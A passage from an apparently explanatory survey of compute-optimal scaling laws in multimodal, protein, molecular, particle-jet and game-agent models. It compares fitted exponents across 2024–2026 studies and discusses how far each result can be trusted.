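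Methods designed to learn features for recognition need much less compute to classify images than next-pixel prediction does. Yan and colleagues project that next-pixel prediction would need around $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach about 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. That is at least 2,000 times as much as the 2 to 5 × $10^{20}$ FLOP with which recognition methods reached comparable accuracy. Both approaches improve with scale, but a scaling law for one way of learning from images is a poor guide to how well a model can learn from them in another way.

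### Text and images in one model

Companies increasingly train one model on several modalities, but one split between parameters and data may not suit them all. Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University studied this in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), using models trained from scratch. Their models predicted text token by token but learned images by diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise added to an image. The diffusion loss is a squared error, so it cannot be measured in nats as cross-entropy can.

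SigLIP 2, a network its developers had already trained on images and captions, first turned each picture into a grid of features. The main model learned to remove noise from those features rather than from pixels. Tong and colleagues left SigLIP 2 unchanged throughout.

Separate IsoFLOP curves for the text loss and image loss of the same models gave different scaling exponents. For text, the best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.47}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.53}$, close to the Chinchilla result. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. Dividing the data exponent by the model-size exponent shows how fast data should grow with model size $N$, which is $N^{1.13}$ for text and $N^{1.70}$ for images. The amount of image data needed relative to text is therefore 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. A developer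 would have to train the model on too few images or on far more text than is optimal for its size.

Tong and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models partly solve this problem. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One of the models had 13.5 billion parameters but used only 1.5 billion for any one token. Since the compute needed to run the model depends on the parameters used for each token, a developer can add experts to increase how much the model can store with little extra compute.

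In models with 16 times as many experts as each token used, the data exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. The gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.05, almost entirely because the text exponent rose. With these exponents, the demand for image data relative to text would rise only about 5-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion active parameters, and about 10-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion. Tong and colleagues suggest that the unused experts provide the extra capacity text needs, so more of the compute can go into data.

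An exponent gap of 0.05 is smaller than the spread that different fitting methods produced from the Chinchilla runs alone. Comparing two losses from the same models removes some sources of error, so the finding that images needed more data than text is more reliable than the estimated gap. The projections to a trillion parameters depend heavily on the size of the gap.

### Sound, and a different answer for images

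*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) added sound. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models, with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens. Each model learned to predict the next token in text, images, audio or a mix of two or all three. One tokenizer converted images into tokens from a vocabulary of 131,000, and another converted each second of sound into 40 tokens.

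Both loss exponents were 0.34 for text and about 0.5 for images, so loss fell faster for images as either parameters or data grew. These exponents imply an even split between parameters and data for text and a nearly even one for images. The main results give $a$ as 0.50 for images, but the fuller list of fitted constants implies about 0.47.

Audio scaled differently. Its loss fell as $N^{-0.32}$ and $D^{-0.52}$, which implies that the best model size grows as $C^{0.62}$ and the data as $C^{0.38}$. This result is less certain than the one for text. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law to random subsets of the runs, the data exponent for audio varied with a standard deviation of 0.17, enough to bring the split close to even. A fit to only the three smallest models gives an exponent for model size of about 0.37, which would mean that data should grow faster than model size. They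 cite an earlier study of dense audio models that also found 0.37, and think their sparse models and more carefully filtered recordings may explain the difference.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, got a third result in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained mixture-of-experts models on text and on documents that combine text with images. The models read the images but predicted only the text. The best model size grew as about $C^{0.65}$ for plain text. For text that accompanied images, the exponent fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as image-text data rose from 10 to 30 percent of the amount of plain text.

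| Study | Form of the images | What the model predicts in image data | $a$ for image data | $a$ for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Pixels | The next pixel | 0.55 | – |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Features from SigLIP 2 | The noise to remove | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Features from SigLIP 2 | The noise to remove | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Codes | The next code or caption token | 0.47–0.50 | 0.50 |
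| Wu and colleagues | Patches of pixels | Only the accompanying text | 0.62–0.69 | 0.65 |

The text column is a useful check because the type of data is the same in every study. Its exponents range from 0.41 to 0.65, so differences in method alone can change $a$ by more than 0.2. The high values from Wu and colleagues may have the same cause as the 2020 results, since Wu and colleagues also took losses from partway through training. In a follow-up by the same group, two ways of finding the minimum gave text exponents of 0.65 and 0.58 from the same runs.

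Comparing images with text within each study is more informative than comparing results across the studies. Tong and colleagues found a clear difference between images and text in their dense models, while Khandelwal and colleagues found almost none. Mixture-of-experts layers cannot explain why the two studies' image exponents differ, because adding them changed Tong and colleagues' exponent only from 0.37 to 0.36. When counting parameters, Khandelwal and colleagues include the experts that a token does not use, while Tong and colleagues leave them out.

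A likelier reason is that the groups measured different things. Khandelwal and colleagues' image loss includes captions as well as image codes, and captions may scale much like other text. The training objective differs too. In the table, the two studies whose models predict pixels or codes in sequence found a near-even split, while the one that uses diffusion did not. For text, Yang and colleagues found that the best size for a diffusion model was smaller than for an ordinary model at the same budget, so the objective can shift the optimum even with the same data.

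SigLIP 2 may also matter because it had already learned to recognize what pictures contain, so the main model might need less capacity of its own. The scaling law includes neither SigLIP 2's parameters nor its training compute. When Tong and colleagues added experts, the image loss kept improving with SigLIP 2 features but leveled off with a more conventional compressed format, which suggests that the form of the images affects how much extra parameters help. Settling the question would require varying the tokenizer and the objective separately on the same images. Until then, the finding that images need more data than text is better treated as a result about one way of training on images than about images in general.

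### Do modalities interfere with each other?

A model that learns several modalities must share its parameters among them, and what it learns from one may help or harm another. Khandelwal and colleagues added both effects to the standard law. For a modality $m$, such as audio, they wrote

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta_m}},$$

where the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data are

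$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\, e^{c_m(1-h_m)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = U_m\, \phi(r_m)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k \to m} h_k\Big).$$

Here $h_m$ is the modality's share of all training tokens, and $U_m$ is its number of unique tokens. The function $\phi$ accounts for repeated data, as the last part of this section explains. If a model learns only one modality and sees each token once, the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law.

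The constant $c_m$ measures how much performance on a modality suffers when it shares the model with others. It was −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. When a modality makes up 10 percent of the training tokens, the model performs on it as though it had 66 percent of its parameters for text, 47 percent for images and 19 percent for audio.

The constants $v_{k \to m}$ measure how training on modality $k$ changes the value of the data for modality $m$. A negative number means that it makes the data less useful:

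| Added modality | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens, images make up one eleventh of the mixture. The effective amount of text is multiplied by $e^{-0.56/11}$, a drop of about 5 percent. The model learns as if it had about 50 billion fewer text tokens, which raises the data term of the text loss by less than 2 percent.

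Sharing a model clearly hurts performance in these experiments, but the table is only a rough guide to which modality harms which. Leaving out the penalty for sharing increased the average error of the fit by 38 percent. Leaving out all the $v$ terms did not increase the average error, although the worst error rose from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. The two positive values for audio were unstable when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law, so they treat audio as having no effect on text and images.

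Other experiments found that training on images does little harm to a model's text predictions. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved predictions of web text, but adding captioned images made them worse. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, which are written differently from ordinary web pages. On a second collection of text, less similar to the training data, all the mixed models did slightly worse than the text-only model.

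Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *More Than Seeing*, the Tencent group's follow-up. They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, but replaced every image in one model's training data with blank padding. If the images themselves interfered with language, the model with blanks should have predicted plain text better. The two models' text prediction never differed by more than 0.13 percent, and the average difference was almost zero. The growth exponent for the best model size was 0.65 with or without images.

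The pictures helped the model predict the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew with scale. The loss of the model with blanks was about 4 percent higher than that of the model with pictures at the smallest budgets and 8 percent higher at the largest, so the gap grew roughly as $C^{0.25}$. Henighan and colleagues had measured something similar in 2020. In their models, a caption provided about 8 nats of information about its image, and the amount grew only with the logarithm of model size. They estimated that a model would need about 3 trillion parameters to use 20 percent of the information in a caption rather than 10 percent.

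The models in the blank-padding test never had to produce an image, which may be why pictures did not hurt their performance. When Khandelwal and colleagues split their image results by task, text training helped models describe images ($v = +0.40$) but hurt their ability to generate them ($v = -0.72$). Tong and colleagues' models generated images with little damage to text performance, but by default they had separate layers for text and images.

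Experts may also specialize differently from model to model. Tong and colleagues found that most of the 256 small experts in their model specialized in text, and others in images. In Khandelwal and colleagues' model, which had 16 larger experts, text, image and audio tokens went to nearly the same experts. Interference may therefore depend as much on the model's design as on the modalities.

Developers who mainly care about text need to know how much compute images add. In their first study, Wu and colleagues estimated how much more total compute a mixed model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. They estimated 5 percent more when image-text data amounted to 10 percent of the plain text, and 17 percent more when it amounted to 30 percent. Adding that data to the same text and model would raise compute by 10 and 30 percent, so the image-text documents partly offset the compute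 they added by improving the model's predictions of plain text.

### When image and audio data run out

Good recordings and captioned images are scarcer than text, so developers often train on them more than once. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by repeating 5 billion tokens of images or audio up to five times and comparing the results with up to 25 billion different tokens. They described the value of $r$ passes with

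$$\phi(r) = 1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R}\right),$$

where $R$ is the most that repetition can ever add, measured in passes over fresh data. They found an $R$ of 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. Even endless repetition of an image collection is then worth no more than doubling it. The formula gives each pass the following value, as a share of a pass over fresh data:

| Pass | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
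| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 63% | 76% |
| Third | 23% | 43% |
| Fourth | 9% | 24% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% |

The raw results show the same pattern without the formula. Five passes over 5 billion image tokens did no better than one pass over 15 billion different tokens, although they took 67 percent more training. The disadvantage of repeating data grew with model size. It was hard to see in the smallest models, which had too little capacity to benefit from more data anyway.

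Text appears to tolerate more repetition than images and sound do. Khandelwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text did little harm. But they also cite evidence that mixture-of-experts models, the type they used, overfit repeated text faster than dense models do, so their choice of model may explain some of the difference.

They conclude that after two passes, compute is better used on new data or a larger model, but a developer may be unable to do either. For a planned model with 120 billion parameters and a fixed supply of data, they used their law to find the mixture that would best serve all three modalities equally. That mixture included 2.6 passes over 1 trillion image tokens and 5.3 passes over 500 billion audio tokens, and left more than a third of the available text unused.

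## Proteins, molecules and particle physics

Good data can be as hard to find in science as in sound and captioned images. Protein databases are small compared with the web, chemical libraries contain many variants of the same structures, and particle detectors record huge numbers of similar events. Proteins are the best-studied case because biologists already write them as strings of letters, which a language model can process with almost no changes.

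### Two ways to train on proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own letter, and each letter is a token. A model that assigns equal probability to all 20 letters has a loss of $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, compared with 10.4 nats for a text vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A protein model therefore has much less room to improve on each token.

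Some protein models predict the next amino acid from the ones before it, as most language models do. Others use masked prediction, in which the training program usually hides about 15 percent of the amino acids and the model predicts them from those on both sides. Next-token models are better at generating new proteins. Masked models, such as Meta's ESM-2, are more common for predicting a protein's structure or function, where it helps to use the whole chain.

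In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured scaling for next-token and masked prediction on the same data. They trained over 300 models, with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and used about 260 for IsoFLOP curves at seven compute budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule. The best model size for a compute budget $C$ grew as $C^{0.578}$ for next-token prediction and $C^{0.776}$ for masked prediction, while the best amount of data grew as $C^{0.422}$ and $C^{0.230}$, respectively.

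With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore make a next-token model about 4 times as large ($10^{0.578} = 3.8$) and train it on about 3 times as much data ($10^{0.422} = 2.6$). It should make a masked model 6 times as large and train it on only 1.7 times as much data. The fitted formulas give these optima:

| Compute (FLOP) | Next-token: parameters | Next-token: tokens | Masked: parameters | Masked: tokens |
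|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 32 million | 4.9 billion | 5.8 million | 28 billion |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.7 billion | 90 billion | 1.2 billion | 137 billion |
| $10^{23}$ (extrapolated) | 25 billion | 630 billion | 44 billion | 390 billion |

At the smallest budget, the best masked model has almost 5,000 tokens per parameter, and the best next-token model about 150. Cheng and colleagues suggest that masked models' data needs grow more slowly because these models learn more from each sequence. That does not explain why small masked models need so much data. One possible reason is that a masked model gets feedback only on the hidden tokens, while the compute formula counts every token.

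The gap between the two exponents is probably real, because the data, budgets and fitting method were the same. The curves were flat, as in text, so a model could be 80 percent larger or 40 percent smaller than the best size with a loss only about 0.01 higher. Errors that large in opposite directions at the two ends of the compute range would change an exponent by 0.16, less than the gap of 0.20. The masked exponent is less certain. The best masked model at $10^{18}$ FLOP is close in size to the smallest model in the study, so few smaller models can have been tested.

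The loss fell slowly with compute. The exponent was 0.027 for next-token models and 0.034 for masked ones, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 6 and 7.5 percent respectively. Kaplan's exponent for text implies a cut of 11 percent. Like Kaplan, Cheng and colleagues fitted no constant for irreducible loss, so a large irreducible loss would make the exponents look small. Proteins may well have a large irreducible loss, since evolution tolerates several different amino acids at many positions in a chain.

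To test the law, Cheng and colleagues compared their own models with existing ones. The ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters was trained on nearly 1 trillion tokens, using about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. For that budget, the masked law gives about 11 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. The team trained a model with 10.7 billion parameters within the same budget and reported better results than ESM-2 on a range of tasks. The budget was 18 times the largest used to fit the law, so the comparison tested the law beyond its fitted range. However, the new model had more varied training data, which may account for part of the improvement.

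### Overfitting on a familiar database

Many protein models train on UniRef50, a database that groups sequences sharing at least half their amino acids and keeps one representative of each group. The grouping is useful because evolution produces many near-copies of the same protein. Cheng and colleagues cite an ESM experiment in which a model of about 670 million parameters learned better from UniRef50 than from the much fuller UniRef100. But UniRef50 has only about 15 billion amino acids, so developers train on the same data many times. Training the ESM-2 models took about 45 passes over a slightly larger version.

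Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition by training models of 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from UniRef50, about 13 passes through the data. They measured performance on held-out sequences from the same source and on 3,000 newer proteins with no detectable similarity to older ones. For next-token prediction, the larger model brought diminishing returns. For masked prediction, it overfitted severely under all three ways of repeating the data that they tried. They think masked models memorize faster because these models see the context on both sides of each hidden amino acid. Under the fitted law, even at $10^{18}$ FLOP the best masked model would need 28 billion tokens, almost twice what UniRef50 contains.

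Metagenomic sequences solved the problem at this scale. They come from DNA that researchers collect directly from environments such as soil and seawater, and they include many proteins unlike those in the standard databases. After removing close duplicates, Cheng and colleagues had 939 million sequences with 194 billion amino acids. About 72 percent of each training batch came from a collection of mostly metagenomic data. With this data, the larger models' loss fell steadily, and they did much better on the unfamiliar proteins.

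The scaling exponents describe training on fresh data, because they come from this larger dataset and the fit excluded any run that needed more than 200 billion tokens. A laboratory with only UniRef50 would soon run out of fresh data if it followed the recommended split.

### Other protein results

In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about masked models. They trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters on a single pass through 6.5 billion to 20.8 billion tokens of UniRef50. They estimated that the best model size grows with compute, $C$, only as $C^{0.27}$, and the best amount of data as $C^{0.71}$. But every model stopped improving at a loss of about 2.4 nats, with or without learning-rate decay, and they concluded that the scaling laws of text do not hold for protein models.

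The exponents from this study are hard to trust. If all the models end at the same loss, a little noise can change which one appears best. One fit gave a negative value for a constant that represents an amount of data. Another gave 50.6 billion parameters as the best model size for $10^{17}$ FLOP, which is only enough compute to train a model that large on about 330,000 tokens, or around 1,000 proteins.

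Serrano and colleagues found loss values similar to their plateau in reports on other protein models, including one with 100 billion parameters. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the fitted masked loss fell from about 2.5 nats at $10^{18}$ FLOP to about 2.0 at $10^{21}$. The two studies used different test data, so their loss values are not strictly comparable, but a limit common to all masked protein models should have appeared in both. The plateau may therefore come from UniRef50 or from the way Serrano's team trained its models.

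Developers have since scaled next-token prediction much further. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) introduced ProGen3, a family of sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Profluent, the protein-design company that built them, fitted compute-optimal scaling laws to models with 112 million to 46 billion parameters. The largest trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, or 33 per parameter. Its data came from a collection of 3.4 billion proteins containing 1.1 trillion amino acids, according to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3*, so it must have trained on some proteins more than once.

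*Investigation of Scaling Laws for Encoder-Decoder Protein Language Models* (2026) covers over 90 variants of a design with separate networks for reading and writing sequences, ranging from 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Sparse mixture-of-experts variants also did well here, consistently making better use of compute than dense ones.

The choice of tokens may matter as much as the model's design. Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, replaced the 20 amino acid letters with 4,096 learned codes. Each code represents one amino acid and information about its surroundings, so the same amino acid can have different codes in different contexts. A decoder recovered the original amino acid 99.8 percent of the time. With the same kind of next-token model, the loss exponent for compute was 0.020 for letters and 0.038 for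 codes. Ten times the compute would thus cut the loss by 4.5 percent with letters and 8.4 percent with codes.

This does not prove that the codes make compute twice as useful, because the two exponents describe different prediction problems. Random guessing among 4,096 codes gives a loss of 8.3 nats instead of 3.0. The codes also come from an ESM-2 model that had already learned a lot about proteins, much as SigLIP 2 had already learned about pictures. Pourmirzaei and colleagues point out that their comparison cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from that of a larger vocabulary.

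### Molecules written as text

Chemists have several ways to write a small molecule as a line of text. In the most common notation, SMILES, ethanol is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogens left out. Parentheses mark branches, and matching digits mark the atoms that close a ring. The text for the same molecule can be much longer or shorter in another notation, so the notation affects the number of tokens and how predictable each one is.

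In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained next-token models with 500,000 to 1 billion parameters. For SMILES strings from PubChem, a public database, they estimated that the best model size grows with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.69}$, and the best amount of data as $C^{0.31}$. Over five compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{15}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, the best model size rose from about 2.5 million to 700 million parameters, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters fell from 80 to about 3.

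Balaji and colleagues note that this split is close to Kaplan's for text, which had an exponent of 0.73. The agreement offers little reassurance, because later work on text traced much of Kaplan's high exponent to the experimental setup. The chemical experiments may share one of that setup's faults, since their models all used the same peak learning rate and batch size.

Repeated data may also have pushed the exponent up. PubChem provided about 100 million molecules with a median of 47 tokens each, or roughly 4.7 billion tokens. At the largest budget, the smallest model in the comparison had 157 million parameters and needed 10.6 billion tokens, which is more than two passes over the data. Repetition would make that model perform worse than it would on fresh data, which would favor larger models, but only at the top of the compute range.

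Resampling the training runs gave a 68 percent interval of 0.59 to 0.76 for the exponent, which does not cover errors that affect all the runs. The minima also came from a fitted loss surface, with only three model sizes trained near each optimum. Within the range studied, though, the uncertainty matters little in practice, because training every model on 20 tokens per parameter kept the loss within 1 percent of the fitted best value, even where the estimated optimum was far from 20.

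The same study shows how misleading loss per token can be. These are the results for models with 32 million parameters, measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats):

| Notation and tokenizer | Tokens per molecule | Bits per token | Bits per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES, split by atom | 47 | 1.02 | 48.1 |
| SMILES, common sequences merged | 25 | 1.86 | 46.4 |
| SAFE | 53 | 0.95 | 50.2 |
| SELFIES | 155 | 0.33 | 50.9 |

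SELFIES had by far the lowest loss per token because it uses three times as many tokens as SMILES for the same molecule, but its loss per molecule was the highest of the four. The source of the molecules affected the loss even more. At the same model size, the loss was 25.6 bits per molecule for MOSES, a narrow collection of drug-like molecules, and 51.5 for ZINC-22, a very broad library. The loss can therefore be low simply because the molecules in a collection resemble each other.

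In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the notation also changes the compute-optimal split between model size and data. They trained 300 models with 1 million to 650 million parameters on 100 million to 3 billion tokens, using five notations. SMILES and DeepSMILES describe a molecule atom by atom, while SAFE, FragSeq and FragLink divide it into larger fragments. They found that the best split depends on the notation, and that data should grow faster than model size for SAFE but more slowly for the other four.

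The published numbers do not support this conclusion consistently. There are three ways to work out $a$, the exponent for the best model size, from the results:

| Notation | From the fitted loss exponents | From the listed best ratios of tokens to parameters | From the summary slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DeepSMILES | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SAFE | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
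| FragSeq | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| FragLink | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

All three columns describe the same fits, so they should agree, but only the middle one supports the claim about SAFE. The last column shows almost no difference between notations.

The fits may be unstable because loss depended so weakly on model size. For SMILES, the fitted exponent for parameters was 0.017, so the parameter term falls by only about 10 percent when the model grows from 1 million to 650 million parameters. This makes the term hard to distinguish from the irreducible constant. Xu and colleagues also compared loss per token across notations because all five shared a vocabulary, but the SELFIES result shows that a shared vocabulary does not make these losses comparable when the strings differ in length. Notation may change the best split, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

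A cheaper way to deal with untuned settings comes from Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*. They trained masked models of molecules with up to 1.8 billion parameters and added the cost of poor settings to the scaling law itself:

$$\hat{L} = \left(E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) \prod_i \exp\!\left[c_i\left(\ln \lambda_i - \ln \lambda_i^{*}\right)^2\right]$$

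Here $\lambda_i$ is a setting such as the learning rate, $\lambda_i^{*}$ is its best value, and $c_i$ measures how much a wrong value raises the predicted loss. When every setting is at its best value, the product equals 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary law. If $c_i$ were 0.1, doubling the learning rate from its best value would raise the predicted loss by about 5 percent.

Runs with imperfect settings can then help to fit the law instead of distorting it. Wadell and colleagues estimate that their approach saved about $8.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and used about a tenth as much compute as the usual search over a grid of settings. This saving matters in scientific fields, where few groups have enough compute to tune every model size separately.

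### Jets from particle collisions

High-energy proton collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles that physicists use to work out what happened in the collision. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) studied about 180 million jets recorded by the CMS detector at CERN, with an average of 49 particles per jet. A tokenizer turned the momentum and direction of each particle into one of 32,768 codes, and a transformer learned to predict the codes in order of decreasing momentum.

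With nine models from 25,000 to 85 million parameters, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L(N) = 7.193 + \frac{4.15}{N^{0.43}}$$

The exponent of 0.43 is higher than the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, but scaling can reduce the loss very little. According to the formula, the reducible loss is only about 0.05 nats for the smallest model and 0.002 for the largest.

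Amram and colleagues describe this with the "learnable window", the gap between the loss from guessing uniformly and the irreducible loss. It is $10.4 - 7.2 = 3.2$ nats for jets and 8.7 nats for the Chinchilla experiments, which used a vocabulary of almost the same size. Even the smallest jet model covered 98.4 percent of the window. A model that reached the irreducible loss would still be as uncertain about the next particle as if it were choosing among 1,330 equally likely codes, compared with about 5 for text.

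The figure of 1,330 depends on how finely the tokenizer divides the data. Suppose it split every code into two, and nothing in the jet helped predict which of the two came next. The irreducible loss and the loss from guessing would both rise by 0.69 nats. The number of equally likely codes would double, but the learnable window between the two losses would stay the same. The window is therefore the better measure for comparing jets with text.

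The small window makes the compute-optimal split very hard to measure. Amram and colleagues used five budgets that spanned only a factor of ten, and the IsoFLOP curves were nearly flat. Most did not clearly rise on the left, since even very small models performed well. The fit gave $a = 0.92 \pm 0.18$, which means that with ten times the compute, the optimal model would be 8.3 times as large, with a range from 5.5 to 12.6 times. Any factor above ten would mean training on less data as compute grows. Amram and colleagues advise caution about the estimate.

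The power law for data was also weak. Its exponent of 0.74 depended heavily on the smallest dataset. Without it, the range of losses shrank by a factor of nine. Among the larger datasets, the choice of data files and random starting values affected the loss about as much as the amount of data did.

There is so little to learn because around 99.5 percent of the jets are of the most common type, which comes from light quarks and gluons, and the quantum processes that create jets are partly random. The order of the tokens may also make prediction harder. A jet develops like a branching tree, but the tokenizer lists its particles by momentum, so neighbors in the list may come from distant branches.

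Within particle physics, scaling also differs between training objectives. Amram and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to classify jets by their origin, for example to recognize those from heavy particles. Performance kept improving as models and datasets grew by many orders of magnitude, with no sign of leveling off. Rare details of a jet may contribute little to the average next-token loss but a lot to classification. The classifiers also had richer measurements of each particle, so the objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

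### Limits in the data or in the experiment?

All of these studies except the one by Serrano's team favor putting more than half of any growth in compute into larger models. Wadell and colleagues propose using how the best data size $D$ relates to the best model size $N$ to detect the limits of a dataset. Under the standard law, $D \propto N^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the best model size grows much faster than the data when $\beta$ is much larger than $\alpha$. A redundant dataset could produce this pattern, since new examples would mostly repeat what the model had already learned.

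Untuned settings, repeated data and poorly resolved minima can produce the same pattern. The comparison between next-token and masked protein models is the clearest evidence that something other than these faults affects the split, because only the objective changed. For molecules and jets, the high exponents may reflect the data, the experiments or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying a dataset's redundancy while keeping the notation, objective and tuning fixed.

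The supply of data is easier to assess. Combining the fitted laws for next-token prediction with the size of each dataset gives the budget at which the compute-optimal model would need every available token once:

| Dataset | Available tokens | Compute at which the best model uses them all |
|---|---|---|
| UniRef50 proteins | 15 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP |
| Proteins including metagenomic data | 194 billion | $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
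| Profluent's protein collection | 1.1 trillion | $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| PubChem molecules in SMILES | about 4.7 billion | $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP |

The third row extends the law almost 400 times beyond the largest budget in the fit and applies it to a different mix of proteins, so it is only a rough estimate. Its compute is still less than the $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla on text in 2022. Laboratories that want to scale protein models further have to find new sequences, train on old ones again or accept a split that is no longer compute-optimal.

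Chemists can extend their libraries more easily, because software can list molecules that known reactions should produce. ZINC-22 already contains about 96 billion molecules. Balaji and colleagues argue that a model mainly learns the rules for writing valid molecules from such libraries, while natural proteins also carry traces of what evolution selected for. Collecting more jets of the same kind would hardly help, since a model trained on less than 1 percent of the available tokens had already covered 88 percent of the learnable window.

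## Game-playing agents, world models and robots

A model that plays a game or controls a robot chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Developers often start by training such models on recordings, which lets them use the same methods as for text. In behavior cloning, the model predicts the demonstrator's next action from recent images and actions, so it can act directly. In world modeling, it predicts the next image instead, so it can simulate what an action would lead to.

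### Four exponents from one game

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2024) studied both tasks with 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four. The recordings, at ten frames a second, contain 1.63 billion images, each paired with a controller action.

An image tokenizer turned each frame into 256 or 540 image tokens, and 16 action tokens recorded the buttons and joysticks. The world models learned to predict the image tokens, and the behavior-cloning models learned to predict the action tokens. In a second behavior-cloning design, a small network condensed each frame into a list of continuous numbers instead of image tokens, and the transformer read that list in a single step.

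The table gives the exponent $a$ for how the best model size grows with compute, from fits to the best points on the training curves (frontier) and to the whole surface $L(N,D)$.

| Task and input | $a$, frontier fit | $a$, surface fit | Growth of the best model with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World modeling, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.52 | 3.1 times |
| World modeling, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.78 | 4.2 times |
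| Behavior cloning, 540 tokens per image | – | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| Behavior cloning, one continuous input per image | 0.66 | 0.47 | 4.6 times |

Pearce and colleagues preferred the frontier fit, so the last column uses it where one is available. The frontier fit did not work for tokenized behavior cloning because most of those models were still improving when training stopped. With 256 tokens per image, the split matches the one for text, and a later run with 894 million parameters came close to the law's prediction.

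The contrast between the behavior cloning exponents of 0.32 and 0.66 is hard to judge because they come from different methods. The surface fit alone gives a smaller rise, from 0.32 to 0.47. There is stronger evidence for a difference between world modeling and behavior cloning. With the same images, tokens and network, the surface fit gives an exponent of 0.78 for world modeling and 0.32 for behavior cloning. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the best model size was 110 million parameters for world modeling and 11 million for behavior cloning.

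The models with 256 and 540 tokens also differed in their training data, since the former trained on smaller images from a single map and the latter on all seven maps. Pearce and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on RT-1, a dataset of 14 days of people operating a robot arm. They built five tokenizers, with 16 to 256 tokens per image, and used each to train world models on the same recordings. The exponent rose with the number of tokens per image, although none of these models had more than a million parameters.

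### Sparse signals, coarse targets and compressed inputs

Pearce and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap between the tasks. The first is that the two kinds of model learn from different numbers of tokens. An image and its action make up 556 tokens. A world model learns from its errors on 540 of them (97 percent), while a behavior-cloning model learns from its errors on 16 (3 percent), though both use compute to process all 556.

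The other explanation is that actions are coarse targets. Each image code is one of 4,096 possible codes and often represents a particular color and texture found in one part of the map. A player may run straight ahead to escape an enemy, to chase one or to reach a checkpoint, so the action reveals less about the situation. With a sparse and coarse signal, even a small model needs a very long time to learn all it can, so extra compute is better used to train on more data than to make the model larger.

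To check this, they reproduced both conditions in text. They trained models with 4,000 to 17 million parameters to predict characters in Shakespeare, 16 at a time, and got an exponent of 0.63. Then they counted the error only on the last of the 16 characters, sorted the 128 possible characters at random into two classes, and had the model predict only the class. With both changes, the exponent fell to 0.15. This drop of 0.48 is very close to the 0.46 drop from world modeling to behavior cloning on the same type of fit. The absolute values are less reliable, since most of these small models had not trained long enough for a frontier fit.

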